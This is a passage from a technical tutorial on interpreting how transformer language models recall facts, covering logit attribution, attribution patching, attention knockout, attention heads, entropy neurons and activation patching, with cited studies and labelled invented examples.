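where x is the embedding. The attention output appears twice, once as a direct contribution and once as an input to the MLP layer. Direct logit attribution scores only the first appearance.

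Google DeepMind's study found a single head with both direct and indirect effects. The team used prompts about 1,500 athletes and replaced each component's output at the last position with its output for an athlete in a different sport, letting the replacement affect the model's output only by the direct route. The most important head, head 20 in layer 16, had a direct effect by writing information about the sport at the last position. It also wrote to the last token of the athlete's name, and the next five most important heads got a large part of their effect by reading what it wrote there. A list of direct contributions would credit those five heads with effects that partly depended on head 20.

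A high score can also be misleading, because later heads may remove what a head wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written. On average, this cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two words.

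The researchers then looked for prompts on which this first head seemed important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top", and attribution assigned a large share of that preference to the head. When they fed the head unrelated text instead, its attribution score hardly changed, so it could not have been using the sentence to choose "bottom". The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply in the same test.

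The attribution is still arithmetically correct here, since the positive and negative contributions both belong in the sum, but it is a mistake to interpret the positive one on its own. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which can cancel such contributions, and using activation patching to measure indirect effects.

### Gradients as a shortcut to patching

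Activation patching captures direct and indirect effects together, but needs a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. The analyst runs the model on two prompts, for example about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and records each part's output, c in the first run and c′ in the second. One backward pass through the first run gives the gradient of D with respect to every c, which measures how fast D would change if c changed slightly. The estimated effect of replacing c with c′ is

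gradient · (c′ − c)

If c affected the output only directly and σ stayed fixed, the gradient would be d / σ, and the estimate would equal the change in the part's direct contribution. For earlier parts, the gradient also includes all of c's effects through later layers, but the estimate uses a linear approximation of those effects, however large the replacement.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) tested attribution patching on connections between parts of a model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and tended to be about twice as large. The paper therefore gives little reason to trust the size of an individual estimate.

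Attention is one source of error in attribution patching. *AtP* (2024) found that the method wrongly scored many parts as unimportant, especially among queries and keys. If a head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.99, a small change in the underlying score barely affects the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. Lowering the score by 10 would cut the weight to about 0.004, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.1. Weights near zero cause the same problem. By the rule in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a weight of 0.001 becomes large only after the score rises by about 7. *AtP* reduces the error by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps after them.

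Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in their version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, which researchers had also suspected of causing error. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a replacement. They add a second-order term to account for the change in the gradient as c moves towards c′.

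Their results are discouraging for factual recall. They measured the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across five models, this error was 42%–69% on factual prompts, compared with 15%–22% on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The type of replacement is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The factual test replaced a word with a random token, and the other test made a milder change by swapping names, but errors were also lower on a number task that used random tokens. The second-order correction, applied in five steps, cut the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% on the name task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual prompts.

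Zhang and Wang measured effects on the answer's log-probability, so the errors for a logit difference may be smaller. Even so, a gradient estimate on a factual prompt is better for choosing which parts to patch than for dividing up the jump. The list of parts to patch should be long. Even in GPT-2 on the name task, where the estimates were fairly accurate overall, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a shortlist of 20 would have left it out.

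## What attention brings to the last position

A high attribution score does not show whether a head copied the finished answer, "France", to the last position or only one of several pieces of information that together favour it. The most influential account of this step comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J in 2023. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

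Their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLP layers at the subject's last token add many facts about the subject to the state there.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use that information to extract the matching fact from the subject's state.

For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the state at "Tower" would come to contain information about Paris, iron and France. The final "of" would receive information that the answer is a country, and an attention head there would then retrieve "France" from "Tower".

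### Blocking the paths to the last position

The evidence for the order of the last two steps comes from attention knockout, which cuts the last position off from chosen tokens in chosen layers. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of "France".
2. Choose the tokens to block, such as those of "Eiffel Tower", and a window of neighbouring layers.
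3. In every head in those layers, set the score that links the final "of" to the blocked tokens to minus infinity. The softmax then gives those tokens an attention weight of zero.
4. Record the new probability of "France", move the window up by one layer and repeat.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% in relative terms, which would take a probability of 0.50 to 0.20. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest losses in earlier layers. The relation's information therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject's. Geva and colleagues saw this order whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

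The windows covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, just under a fifth of each network. Geva and colleagues chose wide windows because information blocked in one layer can pass through a neighbouring one. But a nine-layer window gives much the same result whether the copying happens in one layer or several. Besides removing one token's contribution, a knockout also increases the head's attention to the remaining tokens. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on "Tower" and 0.2 on "The", blocking "Tower" raises the weight on "The" to 1, and part of the damage may come from the extra information copied from "The".

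### What the subject's state contains

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and removed the common ones. They applied the logit lens to the state at the subject's last token and counted how many of the top 50 words were in the collection. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words rose with depth to nearly 50%. It was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had run.

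Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that the early MLP layers supply most of the associations, although a word can appear in an article about the subject without being a fact that the model can use.

### Extraction events

For the third step, Geva and colleagues examined each attention layer's output at the last position, a(l), separately from the rest of the residual stream. They multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and counted an extraction event if the top-scoring word was the model's final prediction. The table gives their results for GPT-2, with and without knockouts.

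| Source of the update | Tokens blocked from the last position | Prompts with at least one extraction | Average number of extracting layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | 68.2% | 2.15 |
| Attention | Subject | 30.2% | 0.51 |
| Attention | All outside the subject | 31.5% | 0.71 |
| Attention | All except the subject's last token and the last position itself | 44.4% | 1.03 |
| MLP layers | None | 31.3% | 0.38 |

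Attention layers extracted the answer in more than twice as many prompts as MLP layers. Access to only the subject's last token and the last position was enough to extract the answer in 44.4% of prompts. Those two positions therefore hold much of the necessary information, but other tokens also contribute.

At an extraction event, the answer ranks first in the attention output, but its average rank in the subject's state at the same layer was 999.5. The heads therefore do more than copy the most prominent word at "Tower". The exact figure is less reliable, because a few very poor ranks can dominate an average and the logit lens may miss an answer that the subject's state holds in another format.

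Some of the selection may come from the heads' weights. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output matrices map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. This calculation only approximates what the heads do, because it uses token embeddings, whereas real heads receive states that earlier layers have changed.

The same data suggest that a single layer seldom determines the answer alone. The average is 2.15 extracting layers per prompt, or about 3.2 when prompts with none are excluded. In at least a fifth of all prompts, the model gave its answer even though no attention or MLP layer wrote an update that ranked it first. In those cases, the sum of several updates probably put the answer first.

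### Six heads for athletes and their sports

The case for a few decisive heads is stronger in the narrower task of recalling an athlete's sport. In Google DeepMind's study of Pythia 2.8B, described earlier and part of the *Fact Finding* series of posts (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), only a small set of heads and MLP layers had a meaningful direct effect on which sport the model preferred.

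AutoCircuit's software documentation page *Sports players official* identifies the six leading heads, about 0.6% of the 1,024 in Pythia 2.8B: head 20 in layer 16, head 30 in layer 17, head 24 in layer 19, head 9 in layer 21, and heads 15 and 17 in layer 22. All six attend mostly from the last position to the final token of the athlete's name or, otherwise, to tokens such as a line break that seem to be default targets.

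Head 20 in layer 16 was nearly sufficient by itself to identify the athlete's sport. The team took the state at the end of the athlete's name, passed it through this head's value and output matrices, and compared the resulting scores for baseball, basketball and football. This gave the correct sport for 98% of athletes.

The study also supports the account of enrichment. The sport could be read from the name's final token with about 90% accuracy by layer 6 of 32. This information came mainly from the MLP layers, and attention after the first two layers contributed little.

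However, the 98% is for a choice among three sports, and a head can choose correctly among them without raising "baseball" above "his" or "the". The full model's prompt also included an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", before each athlete's name, which the researchers suspected raised the scores of all sports. Without it, Pythia 2.8B often put substantial probability on "his" or "her". The researchers chose to report accuracy because they expected the later heads mostly to strengthen the preference that head 20 had already created. Anyone dividing up the final logit difference would have to count that strengthening.

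### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai and colleagues studied the same size of Pythia model with a broader comparison, and found that many parts contribute to an answer without being able to choose it alone. They sorted heads by whether their contributions came from the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or both, as explained earlier. The types also differ in what they write:

- **Subject heads** raise words associated with the subject, whatever the prompt asks. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". Some of these heads are narrow: head 17 in layer 22 extracts basketball but no other sport. Others cover a range of related facts, such as countries, currencies and cities.
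- **Relation heads** raise many words that fit the relation. For a prompt about a capital, they raise many cities, and by nearly the same amounts whichever country the prompt names.
- **Mixed heads** do both. They draw the correct answer from the subject's tokens and a range of suitable words from the relation's tokens. They often favour the correct answer in the second group too, because earlier layers have passed information about the subject to the relation's tokens.
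- **MLP layers** at the last position raise many words that fit the relation, without favouring the correct one.

The researchers call this recall "additive", meaning that several parts each raise the correct answer directly and favour meaningfully different sets of words that overlap on the correct answer. Two identical heads that both raised "France" would not qualify, because they would favour the same words.

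Their illustration is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "false" is always 1.5. Neither part alone can raise "true" above 1.5, but together they raise it to 2 only when the number is a multiple of 6.

An invented version for the Eiffel Tower prompt shows how this works with words:

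| Invented part | Added to "France" | Added to "Italy" | Added to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Relation head | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| MLP layers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The subject head alone would rank "Paris" first. The relation head and the MLP layers do not distinguish "France" from "Italy". When all these contributions are added, "France" scores 2.0 higher than "Italy" and 3.0 higher than "Paris".

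This differs from the three-step account, in which information about the relation guides a head to the right fact. In the additive account, heads can also write wrong facts, and adding their outputs together corrects for them. As expected, Chughtai and colleagues found that incorrect words associated with the subject and incorrect words that fit the relation both ranked highly in the model's output. Both accounts can be partly right, because the relation can still affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject.

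*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers can give the correct attribute by adding the outputs of a subject head and a relation head. The proof concerns a simplified artificial language, so it doesn't show that large models recall facts this way.

The main evidence for the additive account is also limited. Chughtai and colleagues wrote a small set of prompts by hand and worked mostly with one model, although they briefly checked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and found similar parts. Preliminary results suggested that the output of relation heads depended more on the subject in larger models.

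### Why several contributions can look like one jump

Suppose "France" finishes 5.0 ahead of "Italy" in a 32-layer model, and layers 16 to 19 add 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 to this lead. These four layers make up an eighth of the network but supply 78% of the lead, so a plot of all 32 layers would look like one steep step. Yet layer 17, the largest contributor, supplies only 24%, and if three heads share that contribution equally, each supplies 8% of the final lead.

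Rank would exaggerate the jump further. If the logit for "France" started 3.5 below the leading word's and the gains came entirely from increases in that logit, "France" would take the lead at layer 19, which contributed the least of the four layers.

Geva and colleagues' knockout would also show one large effect here, because a nine-layer window can cover all four layers at once. To find out what causes a jump, an analyst should therefore add up the steps of neighbouring layers and then list the heads in each. If one head supplies most of the total, the jump has a single main source, but the jump in this example has perhaps a dozen.

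### Tests on newer models

Later studies support the broad division between early work at the subject and later work at the last position. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every language model it tested. In LLaVA-style models, which feed images into an existing language model, the early site was missing when the subject was a picture instead of a name. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout experiment in English and other languages, with six-layer windows. Blocking the subject and blocking the relation both did the most damage in layers 10–20, so the relation had no clearly separate, earlier stage.

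The state at the subject's tokens often contains what the model needs to answer long before the answer reaches the last position. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took this state from one layer, supplied it unchanged to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Across 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, that layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though some prompts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

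In many cases, then, the timing of the jump at the last position may depend on when information about the relation arrives, or on which layers contain the heads that can extract the answer, rather than on when the model looks up the fact. Existing experiments do not separate these explanations well.

Hochman and colleagues also found that, in most prompts, no single layer retrieved the fact. The subject's state had to pass through several layers, though often not every layer in the range. For more than 80% of prompts, a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job when the researchers disrupted the others. It is unknown whether a model uses this second set in a normal run.

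The frozen state alone was not always enough. When the researchers replaced the subject's states in the layers below the frozen one with those of a different subject, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts. Other tokens may have needed information that they normally copy from the subject in early layers, or the wrong subject may have interfered with the answer.

Part of the answer may form between the subject and the last position. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) analyzed 889 prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B. The state at "Mozart's" cannot depend on whether "mother" or "father" follows, and the lead of "Maria" over "Leopold" began to grow only at the relation ("mother") and the last position. Both attention and MLP layers wrote the answer there, mostly in layers 20–31 of 32.

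#### Facts that change with the year

The most detailed of the new tests uses facts with more than one correct answer. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models of 7–8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". With 2020 instead, the answer changes from Real Madrid to Juventus, while the subject and relation stay the same.

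The year affected the answer by two routes. In one, the subject's tokens attended to the year in early and middle layers, and heads at the last position later read the updated state. To test those heads, Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed. They removed only what these heads copied from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top word in 52%–67% of prompts, compared with 8%–12% when they did the same to randomly chosen heads that had made similar contributions.

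This confirms that attention to the subject is important, but it is weak evidence that a few heads are decisive. In Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the heads is about 100. Even without those heads' contributions from the subject's last token, the model kept its original answer in more than a third of prompts.

In the other route, attention carried the year directly to the last position. Niwa and colleagues took the attention signal from the year in one prompt and added it to a run with a different year. This restored 37%–49% of the difference in the models' preference between the two answers. When they held the MLP layers at the last position to their original outputs, the same addition restored at most 1%. The MLP layers had therefore turned the year into a preference for one club over the other.

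That result qualifies both earlier accounts. In this case, attention brings information used to produce the answer instead of the extracted answer itself, and MLP layers distinguish the correct answer from a close rival. Chughtai and colleagues did not see MLP layers do this, but their prompts did not ask the model to choose between past and present facts about a subject.

The researchers then tested whether the effects of the two routes add together. They blocked all attention to the year, reopened one route or both, and compared the gains in the logit difference. The separate gains summed to within 5% of the combined gain in three models and fell 7% short in the fourth. Both routes contributed on most prompts, but their shares depended on the relation. The route through the subject supplied 64%–75% of the gain for political offices and 20%–46% for sports teams.

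These tests cover one dataset of English prompts with the year first. If the year came after the subject, the subject's tokens could not attend to it, so the model could not use the first route.

### A few decisive heads or a sum of many

The choice of foil explains much of the apparent conflict between the athletes study and the additive account. In the invented example above, the subject head supplies the whole lead of "France" over "Italy". When the foil is "Paris", the same head favors the foil, and the relation head and MLP layers supply the lead of "France". Google DeepMind's team compared one sport with another, which leaves out anything that raises all sports equally. Chughtai and colleagues included those contributions, so they found more components that contribute to the answer.

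Even when the two answers are of the same kind, the evidence suggests that the preference comes from the combined contributions of several heads, a few of them large, rather than from a single head. The athletes study is the strongest evidence for a single head, but it also found five others that promoted the correct sport. Geva and colleagues found about three extracting layers per successful prompt. The number of important heads probably also varies with the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the relation from the outputs of individual heads. The evidence the classifiers used was spread more widely across heads for some relations than for others, but the model itself may not use those heads in the same way.

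Popovič and Färber's results also show that tokens other than the subject's last one are important sources. Their classifiers chose the right relation out of five in about 90% of cases when given the full output of each head, but in about 65% when given only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token.

A handful of heads in neighbouring layers therefore probably supply much of the lead of "France" over "Italy", with smaller amounts from other heads and MLP layers. A single head might dominate, but the same heads may not dominate for other prompts or relations, such as athletes' sports or people's native languages.

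### How late is "late"?

In many models, the layers where attention extracts the answer start around the middle, though researchers often call them "late" or "upper" layers. Depth in the table is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Some studies number layers from 0 and others from 1, so these depths are accurate to within a few percentage points.

| Study and model | What it located | Layers | Depth |
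|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, GPT-2 | Most heads whose weights map subjects to answers | 24–45 of 48 | 50%–94% |
| Google DeepMind, Pythia 2.8B | Six heads that push the correct sport | 16–22 of 32 | 50%–69% |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Main layers that write the answer at the relation and last positions | 20–31 of 32 | 63%–97% |
| Zahedi and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B-it | "Austin" readable at the last position | 26 of 34 | 76% |

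The Gemma figure comes from the two-step Dallas prompt, where "Austin" became readable at the last position three layers after "Texas". The model may finish earlier on a prompt that needs only one fact. Rana's jumps occur at 47%–71% of depth, a range similar to that of the six heads in Pythia.

In a different type of model, the transfer can also happen later and in a narrower range of layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in masked words and can attend to words on both sides. The information needed for the answer moved from the subject to the masked position in layers 25–28. In ordinary models such as Pythia 2.8B, more than a quarter of the layers come after the main heads, and those layers can still change how far "France" leads and its probability.

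## How the final layers raise, lower and spread probability

Once "France" is ahead, the remaining layers can still change its probability a great deal without changing which country the model prefers. The figures below are invented and describe a 32-layer model.

| After layer | "France" | "Italy" | All other words | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 30% | 3% | 67% | 2.3 |
| 32 | 60% | 6% | 34% | 2.3 |

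The last four layers lowered the other words' logits by about 1.4 and left the two countries' logits alone. "France" became twice as probable, and so did "Italy". The softmax gives an exact way to check for this, because

log p(France) = D + log p(Italy)

where D is the logit difference. Any rise in the log-probability of "France" is therefore the rise in D plus the rise in the log-probability of "Italy". Here D contributes nothing to the rise of 0.69, so the late jump in probability has no bearing on the choice between the two countries.

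### The last layers of GPT-2 small

In *Darkness Visible*, Peter Balogh also measured how often each layer's top token matched the actual next token in Wikipedia text. Balogh numbers the 12 layers of GPT-2 small from 0, so layer 11 is the last.

| After layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 22.7% | 29.5% | 34.4% | 39.0% |
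| Tuned lens | 9.0% | 11.7% | 19.0% | 24.6% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 37.3% | 39.0% |

Under both lenses, layers 7, 8 and 9 each added between 5 and 7 percentage points, while layers 1 to 4 added at most 1.1 each. The last two layers together added 9.5 points under the logit lens but only 4.1 under the tuned lens. Much of what those two layers do is therefore predictable from the state after layer 9, and may be a change of format.

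The last MLP layer could lower the correct token's average probability while making that token the model's top choice more often. Balogh grouped tokens by how many of seven neurons were active. On most ordinary text, all seven are. When none was active, the MLP layer raised the correct token's probability by 18.7 points on average. When all seven were active, it lowered that probability by an average of 2.0 points. The average effect was negative for groups with five or more active neurons, which contained 89% of the tokens. Yet even with all seven active, the layer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times.

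Balogh calls the MLP layer counterproductive on those tokens, but average probability is a poor test of that because training rewards log-probability. A fall from 90% to 88% lowers log-probability by 0.02, while a rise from 1% to 5% raises it by 1.6, enough to offset about 70 such falls.

Balogh argues that the last MLP layer does not look up factual answers itself but adjusts candidates from earlier layers. In a test on 160 factual prompts, the combined output of most of its neurons placed the correct answer in the top ten for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. This is reasonable evidence about the last MLP layer of one small model, and it does not conflict with the evidence that early MLP layers enrich the subject's state.

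MLP layers just before the end can still decide the answer. In one of Balogh's examples, "moon" overtook "planet" at layer 10's MLP rather than at an attention step, though attention may have supplied the information the MLP used. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, had found a similar switch at the same MLP. On prompts such as "The capital of France is", the country's name led after layer 9, and the capital passed it only after layer 10's MLP had run. Read alone with the logit lens, that MLP's output looked almost irrelevant to both words. But it turned the state slightly away from the country and towards the capital, and the softmax magnified the difference.

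### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

A neuron can lower the model's confidence by writing a large vector in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. The vector has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the divisor in the final normalisation, which shrinks every gap between logits by the same factor and leaves the order of the words unchanged.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that some neurons in the last MLP layer work this way. These are called entropy neurons, after the measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of its 768 input directions to almost nothing, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

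To test the mechanism, the researchers fixed six of these entropy neurons at their average activation, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the divisor constant removed much, and in some cases nearly all, of the neurons' effect on the model's error. It made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Direct logit attribution with a fixed divisor would therefore miss most of what entropy neurons do.

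These entropy neurons seem to keep the model from being overconfident. When a passage repeats itself, GPT-2 small gives its top choice for the next word a very high probability. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its usual activation raised the model's confidence further, cutting the entropy of its predictions by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the model's error when its top word is right, but prevents a large error when that word is wrong.

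Four of the GPT-2 small neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied also appear in Balogh's analysis, which gives them different roles. Balogh places two in a group of five that pushes predictions towards "the", "in" and "and", and the other two among ten neurons that lower the probability of wrong candidates. On the tokens where this system is most active, the group of five supplies 54% of the size of the MLP layer's output. Removing the group raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only 0.2%. These results fit the large output and small direct effect on the logits expected of entropy neurons, so the push towards common words may be a minor part of what these neurons do.

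Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B. In 2025, Baroni and colleagues replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2 medium's normalisation with a constant, and the model's three strongest entropy neurons stopped having any effect. The model also became more confident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Ordinary retraining weakened these neurons too, and the researchers suspect that losing them does not explain all of the added confidence.

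*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions given further training, such as instruction training. Both had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. However, a neuron with the same weights in two models can be more active in one, so similar weights don't rule out that entropy neurons contribute to the difference.

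### Heads that lower a word already in the prompt

After "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again. Head 7 in layer 10 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, named this behaviour copy suppression and argued that it is the head's main function on all kinds of text. When they deleted everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They did not explain why the head acts more strongly in some contexts than in others.

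Copy suppression occurs only when a word is in the prompt and the model already favours it. "France" does not appear in "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", so a copy-suppression head has no earlier "France" to attend to. The head could lower the probability of the right answer if the analyst put an example such as "The Louvre is in the country of France" first, so examples should use other countries.

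Results on the capital prompts fit this account. Lv and colleagues found two heads that worked against the model's prediction, including the same head 7 in layer 10. Both mainly suppressed the country's name, which was in the prompt and had ranked first one layer earlier. Removing them barely changed the capital's probability.

Suppression may take a long time to develop during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage at which models pick the right name less often than chance. Heads that copied a repeated name contributed to these errors, and mature suppression developed later. An analyst studying a partly trained model may therefore find the copying without the mature suppression that later corrects it.

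### Pushes towards common words

A model that is unsure of the next word can fall back on how common each word is. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-410M that move the output towards or away from overall word frequencies. One of them brought the output closer to those frequencies by lowering the probability of common words, which the model was otherwise predicting too often.

In the capital experiments, the correct answer's probability fell in the last layer of every model that Lv and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 7B. They traced the fall in GPT-2 small to two sources. Most attention heads in that layer attended to the first token and copied in words such as "and" and "a", and the MLP layer pushed the state towards a frequency-weighted average of all words. When the researchers made the heads attend only to the last position and subtracted the MLP layer's constant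 push, the capital's probability rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. Earlier work had tracked the answer's rank, which did not show the fall, and so had described this stage as stable.

Lv and colleagues interpret the fall as protection against overconfidence. Part of it may occur simply because "The capital of France is" can also continue with "not" or "a", and a good model should leave some probability for such words. The fall was smaller when the prompt included worked examples, which make it clear that a city's name should follow.

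The pattern also appears in newer models. In the family puzzles, Curth and colleagues found that the total probability of relation words such as "uncle" dipped in the final layers of almost all their models, and that entropy rose again after falling in the middle layers. These results show that the spreading is common, but they don't identify which neurons or heads cause it.

### Answers that lead and then lose

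Damping leaves the answer ranked first. In other cases, the correct word ranks first in a middle layer but a different word ranks first at the end, and the interpretation depends on what that word is. In the ten-step puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the end. Its final top word was often a blank line of underscores, and Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format didn't suit the model, so the drop is poor evidence that late layers replaced the right relation with a wrong one.

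The 8% minimum from *Darkness Visible* mentioned earlier means that, on ordinary text, at least one in six of the correct tokens that ever ranked first permanently lost that rank. Each of the last two layers moved the correct token out of first place in at least 1.3% of all cases. Some of these tokens may have ranked first by chance, since a lens that predicts "the" in an early layer will sometimes be right.

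*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) provides the most relevant figures for facts, drawn from wrong answers about facts that the model does know. On average, the correct word apparently reached first place before the output layer in at most about 31% of these failures, and the top five in about 57%. Later layers suppressed it in some failures, but in most it never ranked first.

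Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a stronger claim about a different task, counting the letters in a word. Simple classifiers could read the correct count from the middle layers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but the models' own answers were correct at close to the chance rate. On wrongly answered prompts, the probability gap between the count the model gave and the correct one widened near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap and its MLP added about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP layer added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the widening. Larger and instruction-tuned versions behaved similarly.

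A probability gap can widen without suppression. In the table at the start of this section, the gap between "France" and "Italy" grows from 27 to 54 points while their logit difference stays at 2.3. A classifier's ability to read the right count also does not show that the model ever ranked that count first. Datta and colleagues found more direct evidence of suppression using activation patching, with effects measured by logit difference. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently worked against the correct count.

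Studies of models that also process images or sound have found different patterns. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives only a handful of examples, from image descriptions, in which the correct word led until a deep layer and then fell sharply as a wrong one rose. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) covers 73 sound clips that a model understood from the audio but got wrong from its own written caption. The wrong idea typically took the lead at about the depth where correct answers normally emerge, and kept it. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes how misleading text in the prompt can also cause late reversals. For plain factual prompts, late loss of the correct answer probably accounts for a minority of wrong answers, and an analyst should count the cases in the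 model being studied.

### Telling these changes from the arrival of the answer

| Event | "France" minus "Italy" | Other words | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer arrives | Rises sharply | Other countries fall behind as well | The rise remains with a fixed divisor and appears in the averages of states |
| Entropy neurons change the scale | Shrinks or grows | All gaps change by the same factor | The change vanishes with a fixed divisor |
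| Common words gain | Stays about the same | "the" or "not" rises | The Colosseum prompt shows the same change |
| A head suppresses a copied word | Falls, if "France" is in the prompt | Other favoured words from the prompt may fall | The fall disappears when the prompt no longer contains "France" |
| The answer loses to a rival | Falls below zero | "Italy" or another country leads | The averages of states move towards the rival too |

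Several of these events can occur in one layer, so the analyst should split the layer into its attention heads and MLP before choosing a row. Listing the top ten words before and after the layer also helps. If "France" falls from first to third because "the" and "a" have passed it, its lead over "Italy" may be intact.

A shift in the last two layers often reflects a change in confidence, but depth alone is not a reliable sign of this. In GPT-2 small, "moon" passed "planet" in the second-last layer. A general push towards common words probably doesn't explain this, because "planet" is a plausible rival of the same kind. A change of divisor cannot explain it either.

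## Testing which parts cause the preference

A head can add 1.6 to the lead of "France" without the answer depending on it, because another part of the model might supply the same lead if the head didn't. To test whether the answer depends on the head, an analyst has to change the head's output and run the rest of the model with that change. Activation patching replaces the output with the head's output on a second prompt, so the analyst controls what differs between the two runs.

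### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda describe the method with three runs, here applied to the Eiffel Tower prompt:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and save its internal states.
2. **Altered run.** Run it on "The Colosseum is in the country of" and record D, the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy".
3. **Patched run.** Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one state with the saved one from the clean run. Let every later step proceed as usual and record the new D.

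The score is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch recovers:

recovered share = [D(patched) − D(altered)] / [D(clean) − D(altered)]

Suppose D is 5.0 in the clean run and −5.0 in the altered run. A patch that brings it to −4.0 recovers 1.0 of the 10.0 difference, or 10%. Patching in a state that works against the answer can give a negative score.

The two subjects should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt matches a position in the other. Two quick tests catch most coding mistakes. Replacing a state with itself must change nothing, and replacing the last position's state after the final layer must recover exactly 100%.

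A patch can also score highly by damaging the model's computation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, because the altered run strongly favours "Italy", a patch that merely disrupts the model will lower "Italy" and raise D. In this example, a patch that destroyed all preference between the two countries would bring D to 0 and score 50%. The analyst should therefore check that the logit of "France" itself rises. It also helps to run a control that patches in the same state from a prompt about a Japanese temple, which should weaken "Italy" without raising "France" much.

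### Choosing the altered prompt

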